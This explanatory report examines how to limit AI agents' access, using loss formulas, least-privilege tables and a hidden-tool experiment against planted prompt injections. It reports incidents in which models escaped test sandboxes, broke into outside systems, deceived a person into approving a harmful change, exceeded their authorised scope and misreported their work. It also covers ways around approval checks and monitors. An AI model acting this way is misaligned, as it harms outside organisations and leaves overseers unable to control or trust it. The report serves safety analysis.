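Stix and colleagues recommend that policymakers also consider the deployment context, meaning a system's purpose and the environment where it runs. They identify critical infrastructure, military uses and AI research as high-stakes. They also argue that limits would still be needed even if the problem of misaligned goals were solved, because a system with the right goals can malfunction.

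Some American proposals instead base rules on what a system has done. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 defines loss of control partly as a system behaving contrary to its instructions or operating beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. This definition doesn't require predicting which abilities or tools are dangerous. Read literally, though, it might cover an agent that deletes an email when the user asked only for suggestions, which Stix and colleagues would class as a minor deviation. A rule based on past behaviour also can't prevent the first incident of a given kind.

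### The case for each approach

The best argument for rules about ability is that a model keeps its ability wherever it is used. A developer can test a model before release, while it is still under the developer's control. Afterwards, customers can add tools in an afternoon, and anyone with a copy of the weights can ignore the developer's limits. Rules about access also rely on human approval, and people approve 97% of what agents ask to do. A few developers with expert staff are easier to supervise than thousands of companies and millions of individuals.

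A test of ability measures a model inside a particular scaffold, and a different scaffold can change the score a lot, as it did for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says tests before release can't fully show how agents behave in use, because the user and the product also shape how much autonomy an agent has. Computing power is an even rougher guide, and it doesn't distinguish between two copies of a model with different permissions.

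An advantage of access rules is that the people applying them can usually see what they are regulating. A hospital can check whether an agent has write access to its records without knowing how well the model plans or what its goals are. The same check protects against a skilled planner, a clumsy one and a faulty program like Knight's router. Access rules can also set different limits for different tasks, though the limits make agents somewhat less useful.

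A list of permissions can look complete when it isn't. General-purpose tools allow too many actions to list, logged-in browsers give agents access that nobody recorded, and tools that are harmless alone can be harmful in combination. Governments have a similar problem when they try to monitor access across a whole economy. Stein worked with the Bank of England on tracking payment tools. Public servers can give early warning of what agents will soon be able to do. An unofficial Google Calendar tool appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added its own and eight months before OpenAI did. But Stein expects this kind of tracking to stop working if agents start to build their own tools as needed.

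Anthropic opposes requiring people to approve every action, arguing that this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its own experiment supports this, though Anthropic sells the agents that such a rule would slow down. IMDA also considers constant human oversight impractical at scale, but it recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. The two positions are compatible if approvals are rare enough for people to take them seriously. If irreversible actions really make up only 0.8% of calls, a company could ask for approval on all of them without interrupting the other 99.2%.

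## How can access be limited, and at what cost?

The best argument for limiting access is that a limit can cap the loss even if nobody knows how well the model plans or what its goals are. This works only if something outside the model, such as a bank, enforces the limit; Knight Capital had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it.

### The most a payments agent can lose

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The bank refuses any single transfer above $1,000 and any transfer beyond 20 a day, and the company's staff notice errors after two days. Then:

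maximum loss = largest transfer × transfers per day × days until someone notices × number of agents

One agent can lose at most $1,000 × 20 × 2 = $40,000, and 500 such agents can lose at most $20 million. These maximums are the same whether an agent misreads invoices, obeys a fraudster or tries to steal, and, as long as the bank's enforcement works, they don't change if the company switches to a model that plans far better.

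The company can lower each number. The table gives the maximum loss after each change alone and after all of them together.

| Change | One agent | 500 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | $20 million |
| Cap each transfer at $250 | $10,000 | $5 million |
| Allow 5 transfers a day | $10,000 | $5 million |
| Notice errors after one day | $20,000 | $10 million |
| Cap all agents together at $200,000 a day | $40,000 | $400,000 |
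| All four changes | $1,250 | $200,000 |

These results depend on how the bank limits transfers. If its count resets at midnight, an agent that goes wrong at 11 p.m. on Monday can make 60 transfers by 11 p.m. on Wednesday instead of 40. The $40,000 figure holds only if the bank counts transfers over any 24-hour period. Noticing an error within an hour doesn't help much, because an agent can make all 20 transfers in a minute. An hourly limit would fix that.

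The 500 agents lose the full $20 million only if they all go wrong at once. This is plausible because they probably run on the same model with the same instructions. Even different models tend to make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

The two-day figure is the weakest of the four because it depends on the staff rather than the bank. If the agent also writes the payment records, its errors may look normal for weeks. The company could instead give each agent a total allowance of $40,000. This would limit each agent's losses to $40,000 between renewals even if nobody noticed an error, but a person would have to renew the allowance each time it ran out.

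The formula covers only money that leaves through this account. An agent that reads invoices could also leak a supplier's bank details, which a cap on transfers would not prevent. The company needs a separate limit for each kind of harm, and it may not think of every kind.

### Least privilege

The company in this example has given its agents more access than they need. An agent that normally makes three transfers of about $200 a day uses about $600 of its $20,000 allowance. Security engineers have warned against such excess for half a century. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included least privilege in a list of principles for protecting information in computer systems. Under this principle, each user and program has only the access needed for its work, mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors. Saltzer and Schroeder compared it to the military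 rule of "need to know".

The table lists the main ways to apply the principle to the payments agent.

| Measure | Example | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a tool | Take away the web browser | Everything the agent could do only through that tool | The same effect through another tool |
| Replace a general tool with a narrow one | A "pay an approved supplier" function in place of a browser logged in to the bank | The kinds of action the agent can take | Paying the wrong approved supplier |
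| Read-only rights | The agent can view invoices but not edit them | Changes and deletions | Leaks of what the agent reads |
| Scoped, expiring credentials | A key that opens one account for one hour | Which systems the agent can reach, and for how long | Misuse of that account within the hour |
| Caps on money and rate | $1,000 a transfer, 20 transfers a day | The size of the loss | Many small errors below the cap |
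| Reversible actions | The bank holds each transfer for three days | How long an error lasts | Errors that nobody notices in time |
| Human approval | A person confirms each new supplier | Actions that a careful person would recognise as wrong | Requests that people approve without reading |

Unlike removing a tool, delaying transfers helps only if someone checks them while they wait. If staff notice errors after two days and the bank holds every transfer for three, staff can cancel all 40 wrong transfers, and the loss falls from $40,000 to nothing. But suppliers get their money three days later.

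Agents that can start other agents need further limits, because otherwise the company doesn't know the last number in the formula. Reid and colleagues recommend a ceiling on how many sub-agents can run at once, and an automatic time limit on each one in case its supervisor stops and leaves it running. They also recommend narrowing authority every time one agent hands work to another. For example, a payments agent that asks a sub-agent to check an invoice should pass on only the right to read that invoice.

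### Choosing limits for a particular system

Stix and colleagues propose a three-part framework for deciding which of these measures a system needs. It considers the deployment context first, then affordances and permissions. An army might use one AI system to transcribe old documents and another to help choose targets. Both work in the same environment, but their purposes differ, and only the targeting system is high-stakes. Stix and colleagues call a setting high-stakes only if a malfunction would probably do severe damage, and if complexity and a lack of time to respond could let the damage spread. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

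They then go through each affordance and permission, asking whether the task needs it, what else it would let the system do, and how to narrow it. Their worked example is an agent that summarises and answers a person's email. Its owner first plans to give it internet access, the calendar, the computer's files, and the right to read, send and delete emails and download attachments. After the review:

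- The agent loses internet access, because the user can supply whatever it needs to reply.
- It can archive emails but not delete them, so the user can always get them back.
- It can open one folder, which only the user can add files to.
- It sees when the user is busy but not what the appointments are.
- It remembers only the current email thread, so that it can't reveal what someone else wrote.
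- It can't download attachments, or can download only less risky types such as PDFs.
- It may need the user's approval before it sends anything.

This agent is much safer, but it can't look up a train time or find an address in last month's emails. Stix and colleagues accept some of this loss and let the user decide how to balance safety against usefulness. They don't consider attackers who send the agent emails with hidden instructions, which would be a serious risk for a real email agent.

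Stix and colleagues start with access because researchers still understand capabilities and propensities poorly. For example, researchers disagree about whether a system would have to be able to copy itself before it could escape control. They also have no agreed way to judge a combination of capabilities, such as moderate skill at both hacking and persuasion. Limiting access, such as by removing a system's permission to delete emails, doesn't require settling these questions.

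The framework from Stix and colleagues still requires some knowledge of the model's capabilities. Its checklist includes questions about what behaviour each affordance would unlock "given the AI system capabilities" and whether the system could manipulate people into granting it more affordances. Someone who knows nothing about the model can follow most of the checklist but can't answer those questions. The checklist also calls for a new review when a more capable model replaces the old one. Stix and colleagues don't test how much their framework reduces harm, so the case for it depends on reasoning like that in the payments example.

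### Restricting more than access

Bengio and colleagues list several ways to make an AI agent less dangerous, including limits on the model itself. Developers could narrow its knowledge to a single field, reduce the scope of its actions, or limit it to planning over a short horizon. They could also have a separate, trustworthy AI check its actions. Of these measures, only reducing the scope of action limits access in the sense that Stix and colleagues use. Narrow knowledge and a short horizon both weaken planning.

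Customers can limit an agent's access more easily than its capabilities. A hospital that buys an agent can give it read-only rights, but it can't make a general model forget chemistry. To produce a model without that knowledge, a developer would have to train one on limited data or use distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one on a particular task. Bengio and colleagues cite systems that drive cars or assist with medical work as examples of narrow AI. They also suggest limiting a narrow agent's actions to its speciality, so that a drug-discovery system could operate its laboratory robot and nothing else.

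The horizon is harder to limit than it looks. A company can end each session after ten steps and erase the agent's memory, but a user can paste the result of one session into the next. As the scaffold experiments showed, a few sentences of instructions can also get a model to plan when it otherwise wouldn't. How much a short horizon reduces an agent's usefulness depends on its job. It would barely affect the payments agent, because paying an invoice takes only a few steps, but it would make an agent that writes software for hours almost useless.

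Bengio and colleagues think removing any one pillar of agency would prevent most kinds of loss of control, but their own design restricts two. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, has no goals and very few affordances, since it can only output the probability that an answer is true. They restrict both because agency comes in degrees, and a developer who thinks a pillar is gone may have removed only part of it.

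### An experiment with hidden tools

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, tested a way of applying least privilege at every step of a task. They argue that a tool gives an agent authority as soon as the agent can see it. An agent summarising an email doesn't need a "send" tool, but if it can see one, instructions hidden in the email can lead the agent to use it. Security engineers call a program tricked into misusing its authority a "confused deputy", after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. In Hardy's example, a program that could write to its company's billing file overwrote it because a user named that file as the place to save output.

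Iyer and Babu's software decides which tools the model can see. People first label each tool as low, medium or high risk, and list the facts that must be true before anyone uses it. Sending an email, for instance, requires a confirmed recipient. At each step the software searches for the best route to the goal, giving each route a score and choosing the lowest:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

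A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool adds 1 and a high-risk tool adds 4. A higher setting of λ makes the software avoid risk more strongly. Suppose an agent can reach its goal in one step with a high-risk tool or in three steps with low-risk ones. The short route scores 1 + 4λ and the long one scores 3, so the software takes the long route if λ is above 0.5.

The software then shows the model only the next tool on the route. If that tool is risky and a required fact is missing, the software instead shows a tool that can establish the fact, such as one that confirms the recipient. If no tool can establish it, the software stops and asks a person.

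Iyer and Babu tested this on 182 simulated tasks with 100 tools for email, calendars and files. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looked useful before the agent had authority to use it. They planted an instruction to misuse a risky tool in each of these 80 tasks and worded it three ways, for a total of 240 attacks. Their first agent was a simple program that obeyed a planted instruction whenever it could see the tool it needed. It completed every task with each of the methods below.

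| Tools that the agent could see | Average number of risky tools visible per step | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26 | 100% |
| The ten whose descriptions best matched the request | 2.66 | 100% |
| Those that it could run at that moment | 1.51 | 75% |
| The next one on the shortest route | 0.20 | 25% |
| The next one on the best route, after the authority check (λ = 2) | 0.18 | 0% |

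Cutting the number of visible risky tools from 26 to fewer than 3 stopped no attacks, because each attack needed only one tool. The authority check barely changed the number of visible tools but stopped the attacks that still worked.

Iyer and Babu then replaced the simple program with seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon and compared the last two methods. Without the authority check, 25% of attacks succeeded against every model, and with it, none did. All seven models completed every task that required a risky action.

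The models' identical results are weak evidence of how they would behave with a free choice. A quarter of the 80 tasks contained a shortcut that exposed a risky tool too early, and every model used the tool in all of those tasks. But Iyer and Babu's software required the models to choose a tool at each step where possible, and it often showed them only one, so they may have had no way to refuse. The experiment mostly confirms that an agent can't use a tool that the software withholds.

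The protection depends on who can establish the required facts. When Iyer and Babu let the planted text mark a recipient as confirmed, the attack success rate rose back to 25%. The check also doesn't stop an attacker from changing the details of an authorised action. For example, once the agent is allowed to reply to an email, an attacker could still use hidden text to make it send the reply to the wrong address. Iyer and Babu wrote all the tasks, labels and attacks themselves and haven't yet tried the method on other researchers' tests.

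### What agents lose when access is limited

Limits can make an agent worse at its job. When Iyer and Babu set λ to 0.5, their software kept choosing risky shortcuts and then withholding the tools for them. The agent failed half of the tasks that needed a risky action, although each had a legitimate solution. With λ at 2 it failed none, so in this case the failures came from a poorly chosen λ and not from the limit itself.

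Limits can also help. In Kanchi's simulated workplace, both agents finished their work in more episodes when they were blocked from interfering with each other. Hiding tools could also save money, since Iyer and Babu estimate that showing an agent all 100 tools takes about 22 times as much text per task as their method does. But labelling the tools takes work, and their risk labels miss dangerous combinations because each label applies to a single tool.

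The biggest losses probably come from uses that companies never allow. According to Reid and colleagues, organisations usually approve a new system by listing everything it will do and assessing the risks. Nobody can write such a list for an agent that does general office work, so many agents never get beyond the experimental stage. Those that do are usually limited so tightly that they suit only narrow, procedural tasks. Reid and colleagues don't put a number on the loss, which would be difficult to measure because it consists of work that agents never did.

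Proposals for limiting access include having organisations assess an agent's plans one at a time, or treat the agent like an apprentice who earns more responsibility with a good record. An apprentice who does something wrong can lose the job or face legal action, but an AI system can't be held to account in the same way. A good record with limited access also doesn't show how an agent will behave with more, as Llama 3.1's behaviour showed when it was given a transfer tool.

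### Approving requests without reading them

Human approval seems to avoid this loss, because the agent keeps its tools and a person stops the bad actions, but it requires reviewers' attention. If the company with 500 payments agents asked staff to approve every transfer, they would have up to 10,000 requests a day. At 30 seconds each, that is about 83 hours of work a day, or more than ten full-time employees. If staff approved only payments to new suppliers, and these made up 2% of the total, reviewing them would take less than two hours a day.

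Staff who face thousands of similar requests would probably also grow careless, as Anthropic's testers did. Researchers call this approval fatigue. If the staff did no better than those testers, they would approve about six of every seven dangerous requests.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of file problems that happened outside tests. In 105 of them, missing or inadequate user review was part of the cause. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't explain what the command would do. Some reports belong to both groups. One agent asked to run a file called setup.py, which is a routine step when installing software, but approval let it run any code the file contained. The reports come from people who had problems, so they can't show how often approval fails.

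*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that people may approve an agent's requests repeatedly because they are tired or need to deliver their work on time. A high approval rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they trust the agent. When one interviewee refused several requests, the agent kept looking for another way to do the same thing, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. Removing a permission blocks every command that needs it, not just the one the user refused.

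*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that even a careful reviewer may need information that isn't in the action being reviewed. Suppose a company requires a manager to approve any purchase above $2,000. An agent asks to send a supplier $900 on Monday, another $900 on Tuesday and another $900 on Wednesday. Each request looks fine, and only someone who sees the total of $2,700 would know that the agent has broken the rule.

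*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of research proposals and five commercial agents, found that the products often make users choose between answering constant permission requests and handing the decisions to an AI reviewer that they have little or no control over. Reid and colleagues suggest treating reviewers' attention as a limited resource. An organisation would limit the number of requests per person, slow down its agents when the queue gets too long, and mix known errors into the requests to find out how many the reviewers catch. These checks take time and money, but without them an organisation might not know that its reviewers have stopped reading the requests.

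### Permissions that don't fit the task

Companies can avoid many requests by setting permissions in advance, but an agent's needs may change from hour to hour. The travel model needs a payment account when it buys a ticket but not when it compares hotels. If it spends ten minutes a day making payments but has access to the account all day, it has access for 144 times as long as it needs. Removing the account would stop it from buying tickets, so a permission that is either always on or always off doesn't suit this job.

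*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites earlier research which found that a permission set in advance may not suit a later situation. For example, a user might tell a coding agent that it may always delete files in a temporary folder, then later store something important there. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" settings widen an agent's access without the user noticing. Each setting saves a few clicks, but together they can leave the agent with far more access than the user would have agreed to at the start.

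Permissions can also change while an agent is working. If a manager withdraws an agent's right to pay suppliers in the middle of a long task, a system that checked permissions only at the start would let the payments continue. Reid and colleagues recommend checking again before every sensitive action and interrupting agents when their permissions change. The bank, for example, could check its current list of authorised agents before each transfer.

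A sandbox is an environment where an agent can work freely but can't reach anything outside. It reduces the number of decisions people have to make. Anthropic reports that letting Claude Code act without approval inside a sandbox cut its requests for approval by 84%. But *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* points out that the protection depends on someone setting up the sandbox correctly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring.

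If each of the 500 payments agents needed one 15-minute change to its permissions a week, the company would need about three full-time employees to make the changes. It would be cheaper to give every agent all the permissions that any of them might need, which is how agents end up with a $20,000 daily allowance when they spend $600 a day.

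## Do limits on access hold as planning improves?

The $40,000 ceiling on the payments agent's losses assumes that the agent can't get around the bank. A better planner might gain access to another account, persuade an employee to raise the cap, or do its job so well that the company raises the cap on its own. All three become more likely as planning improves, though some limits are much more vulnerable to these failures than others.

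### Bob and the company bank account

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith describes two ways to control a system through its circumstances. Controlling its options means making an action impossible, for example by keeping the system on a computer without internet access. Controlling its incentives means leaving the action possible but making it a bad choice for the system. For instance, a system might not lie if it expects that people would find out and that this would set back its objectives.

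Carlsmith's example is a contractor called Bob, who wants money for himself. An employer can safely hire Bob even though their aims differ. The employer pays him for his work and doesn't give him access to the company bank account, and the law discourages him from stealing. But the limit on access and the threat of punishment both depend on what Bob can do. If he were a better hacker, he might get into the account anyway, perhaps without the employer knowing, and the threat of punishment would deter him less if he were better at avoiding detection.

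What an agent can reach therefore has two parts:

reachable access = granted access + access the agent can acquire

People set the granted part of an agent's access, and it stays the same if they replace the model with a better one without changing the permissions. The acquired part depends on the agent. A stronger planner that has all of a weaker one's skills can get past any barrier the weaker one can, so this part can grow but not shrink as planning ability improves.

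An agent's chance of getting past several barriers can grow quickly as its planning improves. Suppose three independent barriers protect a bank account and an agent gets past each one 10% of the time. It gets past all three 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. A better planner that gets past each barrier half the time reaches the account 12.5% of the time, so a fivefold improvement at each barrier makes it 125 times more likely to get past all three. In 100 separate attempts, the weaker agent would succeed at least once about 10% of the time, and the stronger one almost certainly would. Real barriers are also rarely independent, since one stolen password may open several of them.

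Bob's good record is also less reassuring than it looks, because if he learns to hack into bank accounts, he may start to consider plans he had no reason to think about before. Carlsmith says more generally that less capable systems have stronger reasons to cooperate with people, because they are less likely to succeed at anything else. An agent's years of good behaviour might reflect good aims or only weakness. Carlsmith concludes that security, monitoring and enforcement have to improve along with the systems they control.

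### Access left open and access taken

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models meant to work in simulations without internet access had a live connection because of a misconfiguration, and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models meant to be isolated from the internet got past the controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

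Anthropic had granted internet access by mistake, so a correct setting would probably have prevented its incidents. OpenAI had controls in place to block internet access, but its agents gained access themselves. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Google and Meta, like Anthropic, traced their incidents to misconfigured tests. So at three of the four companies, the first failure was that people had left access open, which a company can fix without making its models weaker.

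The distinction between granted and acquired access is less clear in the details. A careless grant of access led to Anthropic's models acquiring access to the three organisations, which nobody had given them. OpenAI's agents exploited access that the company had given them for a narrower purpose. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and Anthropic has some interest in calling its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the model.

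Planning ability seems to have mattered more at OpenAI. The company says that the main drivers were agents using very large amounts of reasoning effort, and that 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another had never been solved by any of its models. In AuthorizationBench, extra reasoning effort made almost no difference to how often agents overstepped, but those agents already had the access they needed to do so, while OpenAI's had to find a way out. Extra reasoning may matter most when there is a barrier to get past.

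An agent can be very good at gaining access but plan badly in other ways, such as misjudging whether it needs that access. Most of OpenAI's agents already had the correct answer to their task but kept going because they misunderstood how the test was scored, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

In 2021 Carlsmith used the term "unintentional deployment" for a system breaking out of its training environment and gaining influence in the world without anyone releasing it. The OpenAI incident partly fits that description. Carlsmith had in mind a system that seeks power for its own objectives, while OpenAI says its agents were mainly trying to cheat on their assigned tasks. But OpenAI also says that some of them stopped working on those tasks and sought access and credentials that might be useful to the whole group, which is closer to what Carlsmith feared.

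Both companies were running cybersecurity tests, in which they told the models to break into something and switched off some of the usual safeguards, so these incidents are weak evidence about agents doing ordinary work. Milder examples exist outside such tests. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, a Claude model working on a statistics task tried to get data from a state agency without paying the fee charged to visitors.

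The incidents also bear out Carlsmith's warning that an employer might not notice Bob's break-in. Anthropic's earliest cases date from April, but the company found them only in late July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. At OpenAI, a team saw an agent using the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a security problem in early July didn't know how significant that was. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Many of these may be harmless, and nobody yet knows how often agents get past their limits.

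### Persistence and scope

OpenAI has also held back a model partly because it didn't reliably stay within its limits. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user and didn't always accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation.

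The same model was better at complex tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it was less prone to stopping before a task was complete, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". Jain said it was hard to balance keeping an agent within its scope against letting it push through obstacles.

Training that rewards an agent for trying another way when a web page doesn't load may also teach it to try another way when it lacks permission, because in both cases it has failed to do something. To respect limits on access, the agent has to recognise that they are deliberate, unlike the page failure. Better planning might help it see this, but it would also help it find a way around the limits.

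The difficulty Jain described arose in training one model, so it doesn't prove that persistence and respect for limits always conflict. OpenAI's tests measured whether the model kept to limits it was able to exceed, so they provide little evidence about whether it could have broken through a barrier designed to stop it.

### People who widen access

An agent doesn't have to break through a barrier if it can manipulate someone into removing it. The checklist from Stix and colleagues covers this possibility.

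Something similar happened when the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), the model used deception to press a real person to approve a harmful change to shared software. Anthropic, which disclosed the incident in October, said it was "very difficult to shift" the model from this course, even after telling it that real people were involved.

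Most of the AI's effect in the persuasion experiments faded within months, but even brief persuasion can be enough to get a person to approve an action. A changed opinion has to last until an election to affect the vote, while an approval takes effect at once, and regretting it a minute later does not undo the result.

People also widen an AI's access without being manipulated into it. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes an employee whose company had apparently kept an AI assistant out of its internal documents. The employee asked the assistant whether there was another way in, and it said there was. The account comes from a company that sells security products, but the behaviour is easy to believe. The employee thought the assistant had permission, and the company didn't know that its restriction no longer worked.

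How well limits on an agent's access hold depends partly on who can grant more. If each of 500 employees can do so, the limits are only as strict as the most permissive employee makes them. Better planning makes this worse because people have more reason to grant access to an assistant that does good work.

### Why a good limit gets more expensive

The strongest pressure to widen access is probably commercial. Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic incentives to use AI systems for more complex, higher-stakes work and to give them broader affordances and permissions. Action tools make up a rising share of the tools developers download, which fits this expectation.

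Better planning adds to the pressure to loosen limits on access. Suppose a company can let an agent complete a job unsupervised, and that a successful job is worth $100 and a failed one costs $50. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time earns an average of 0.3 × $100 − 0.7 × $50 = −$5 per job, so the company loses nothing by withholding access. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time earns an average of $85 per job, which the company gives up each time it withholds access.

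This leaves out rare disasters. If one job in 10,000 causes a $1 million loss, disasters cost an average of $100 per job, and the company should still withhold access. But the company may not realise this, because after 1,000 jobs it has about a 90% chance of never having seen a disaster, and the agent would look safe from its records. The company also has less reason to care if someone else bears the loss, as happened with the organisations that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models entered.

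Liability can correct some of this. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Evgeny Zaretskov, a security executive, argues that a company remains accountable for an agent because it chose the system and decided how much authority to give it. If courts agree and the company can afford the damages, it has reason to count the $1 million loss. But an employee who wants to finish a job quickly still has little reason to consider that loss.

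Companies do sometimes resist the pressure. OpenAI shelved the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the company also stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after another agent, which was supposed to work offline, reached a public chatbot on 20 September. OpenAI said the pause would last until it had further precautions in place, so this is better evidence that companies will delay wider access than that they will give it up.

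### The "state of vulnerability"

Stix and colleagues combine these pressures into an argument about society as a whole. They define a "state of vulnerability" as one in which highly advanced AI systems have, or could acquire, enough resources, affordances, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control if something sets it off. They think capabilities will keep improving and people will keep giving systems more access, so society will probably reach this state unless it handles both trends strategically.

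A loss of control could then result from misalignment, in which a system pursues the wrong goals, or from a "pure malfunction", in which a system with acceptable goals goes wrong in some other way. Stix and colleagues doubt that anyone will eliminate both, since occasional malfunctions would remain even if misalignment were solved. They conclude that society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever.

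Stix and colleagues' premise about capabilities fits the record so far. Their claim that access will keep widening is also plausible, though the pauses at OpenAI show that incidents can reduce access. It is harder to be confident that access will widen enough for society to cross a threshold, because nobody has established how much access or skill a system would need. Stix and colleagues also say that they don't estimate the likelihood of particular scenarios.

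A lot also depends on which kind of loss of control they mean. The "bounded" kind does great damage but people could contain it at a high cost, while the "strict" kind ends in human extinction. A system needs much less access to cause the bounded kind, so the argument is stronger for that outcome. People may also still be able to stop a threat before it leads to either one.

The conclusion that a trigger will come "eventually" depends on how the yearly risk changes. If the chance of a trigger were 1% every year, the chance of at least one would be about 10% over ten years and 63% over a hundred, and it would keep rising towards certainty. If the yearly chance started at 1% and halved every year, the chance of at least one would never exceed 2%. The argument therefore holds only if the yearly risk stays up or falls slowly. More AI systems would raise that risk, and better safeguards would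 lower it.

Stix and colleagues partly accept this when they recommend holding the state of vulnerability in "perennial suspension", meaning that the conditions for disaster exist but nothing sets it off. Their measures include acceptable-use policies, emergency plans, tests before deployment, and constant monitoring by people and AI.

A system that is only malfunctioning doesn't try to get more access, so a strict limit on the access it is granted works however capable it is. A misaligned system may try to get past the limit, and whether the limit holds then depends partly on how well the system plans. Good permissions could therefore protect a company against malfunctions and still leave it exposed to misalignment.

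### Can enforcement keep up?

Bob's employer can respond to a better hacker by buying better security. Carlsmith points out that people could use other AI systems to help with this, including ones that don't plan or whose behaviour they have good reason to trust.

Companies have started to tighten both access limits and monitoring. OpenAI says it is putting much more computing power into software that reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts, building more isolated test environments, and restricting internet access. Engadget reports that Anthropic has moved some tests offline, heavily restricted some of its models' internet tools, and built software to detect and block the kinds of behaviour it found.

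There is some sign that detection is getting faster. In July, OpenAI's security alert came ten days after its agents first broke into an outside company's systems. In the September case that Mint describes, monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes. The comparison is rough because the incidents were very different in scale. In the September case, it still took about two and a half hours to stop the training run, which is enough time for an agent to do a great deal.

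A good automated check may not be enough if the agent can keep trying. One that Anthropic tested in Claude Code blocked 89% of dangerous commands. If an agent made ten different attempts and the check judged each one independently, at least one would get through about 69% of the time. If the software ended the session at the first block, the chance of one getting through would stay at 11% however persistent the agent was. But users would find it annoying to lose a session because the check had blocked something harmless.

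Defenders have one advantage in that they can attack their own systems first. A company can use its best model to look for weaknesses before it gives any agent access, and repair what it finds. But OpenAI expects that many other models, including ones anyone can download, will soon have abilities comparable to its own models'. Organisations that can't afford this kind of testing will then face agents that they don't control and that no owner is willing to restrain.

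Institutions enforce other limits. The payments agent can't raise its own cap because the bank sets it, and Narayanan and Kapoor's reply to fears about superintelligence relies on outside limits like this. Being outside isn't enough by itself, though, since OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, which was also outside. A bank, court or land registry is harder to defeat because it keeps its own records and can reverse a transaction afterwards. To keep stolen money, an agent would have to defeat both the payment system and the later correction.

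Institutions also respond to commercial pressure. If customers want their agents to make large payments, banks will compete to let them. Although the agent can't change the cap, people may raise it because the agent is useful.

### Newer models and respect for limits

If newer models keep to their limits willingly, it matters less whether they could get past them. Some evidence suggests that they do. In Anthropic's three incidents, the oldest model continued after recognising that its target was probably real, another reached the correct conclusion but rejected it after further reasoning, and only the newest stopped without prompting. Anthropic warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. It also says, according to the Associated Press, that its newer models are less likely to take destructive actions of the kind Mythos 5 took. In Kanchi's tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus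 5.5 also left the other agent alone.

OpenAI's models have a more mixed record. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute ran those tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have suspected that it was in a simulation. GPT-6.1 Astra then did worse than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's own tests. A new version can be worse at staying within limits than the one before it, so a company can't assume that a more capable model will be better at this.

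It is also hard to verify whether limits on access hold. Carlsmith worries that a capable system might recognise a test and behave well only until it has real influence. In Anthropic's incidents, conversely, the models mostly mistook the real world for a test and so saw no harm in attacking it. Test behaviour is a poor guide to real behaviour if the system misjudges whether it is being tested, or behaves strategically when it recognises a test.

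### Limits that don't need a weak agent

The table compares limits on the payments agent by what the agent would have to do to defeat each one.

| Limit | What would defeat it | How much better planning helps |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction not to spend more than $1,000 | Ignoring the instruction | Little, because even a weak agent can do this |
| Approval by an employee | Misleading or tiring the employee | A lot |
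| A check in the software that runs the agent | Finding a gap in the check or changing it | A lot |
| A cap that the bank enforces | Breaking into the bank or persuading someone there | Only at a much higher level of ability |
| A three-day hold on every transfer | Hiding the transfer until the hold ends | Some, less if staff check the bank's own records |
| An account that holds only $40,000 | Nothing, for money in that account | Not at all |

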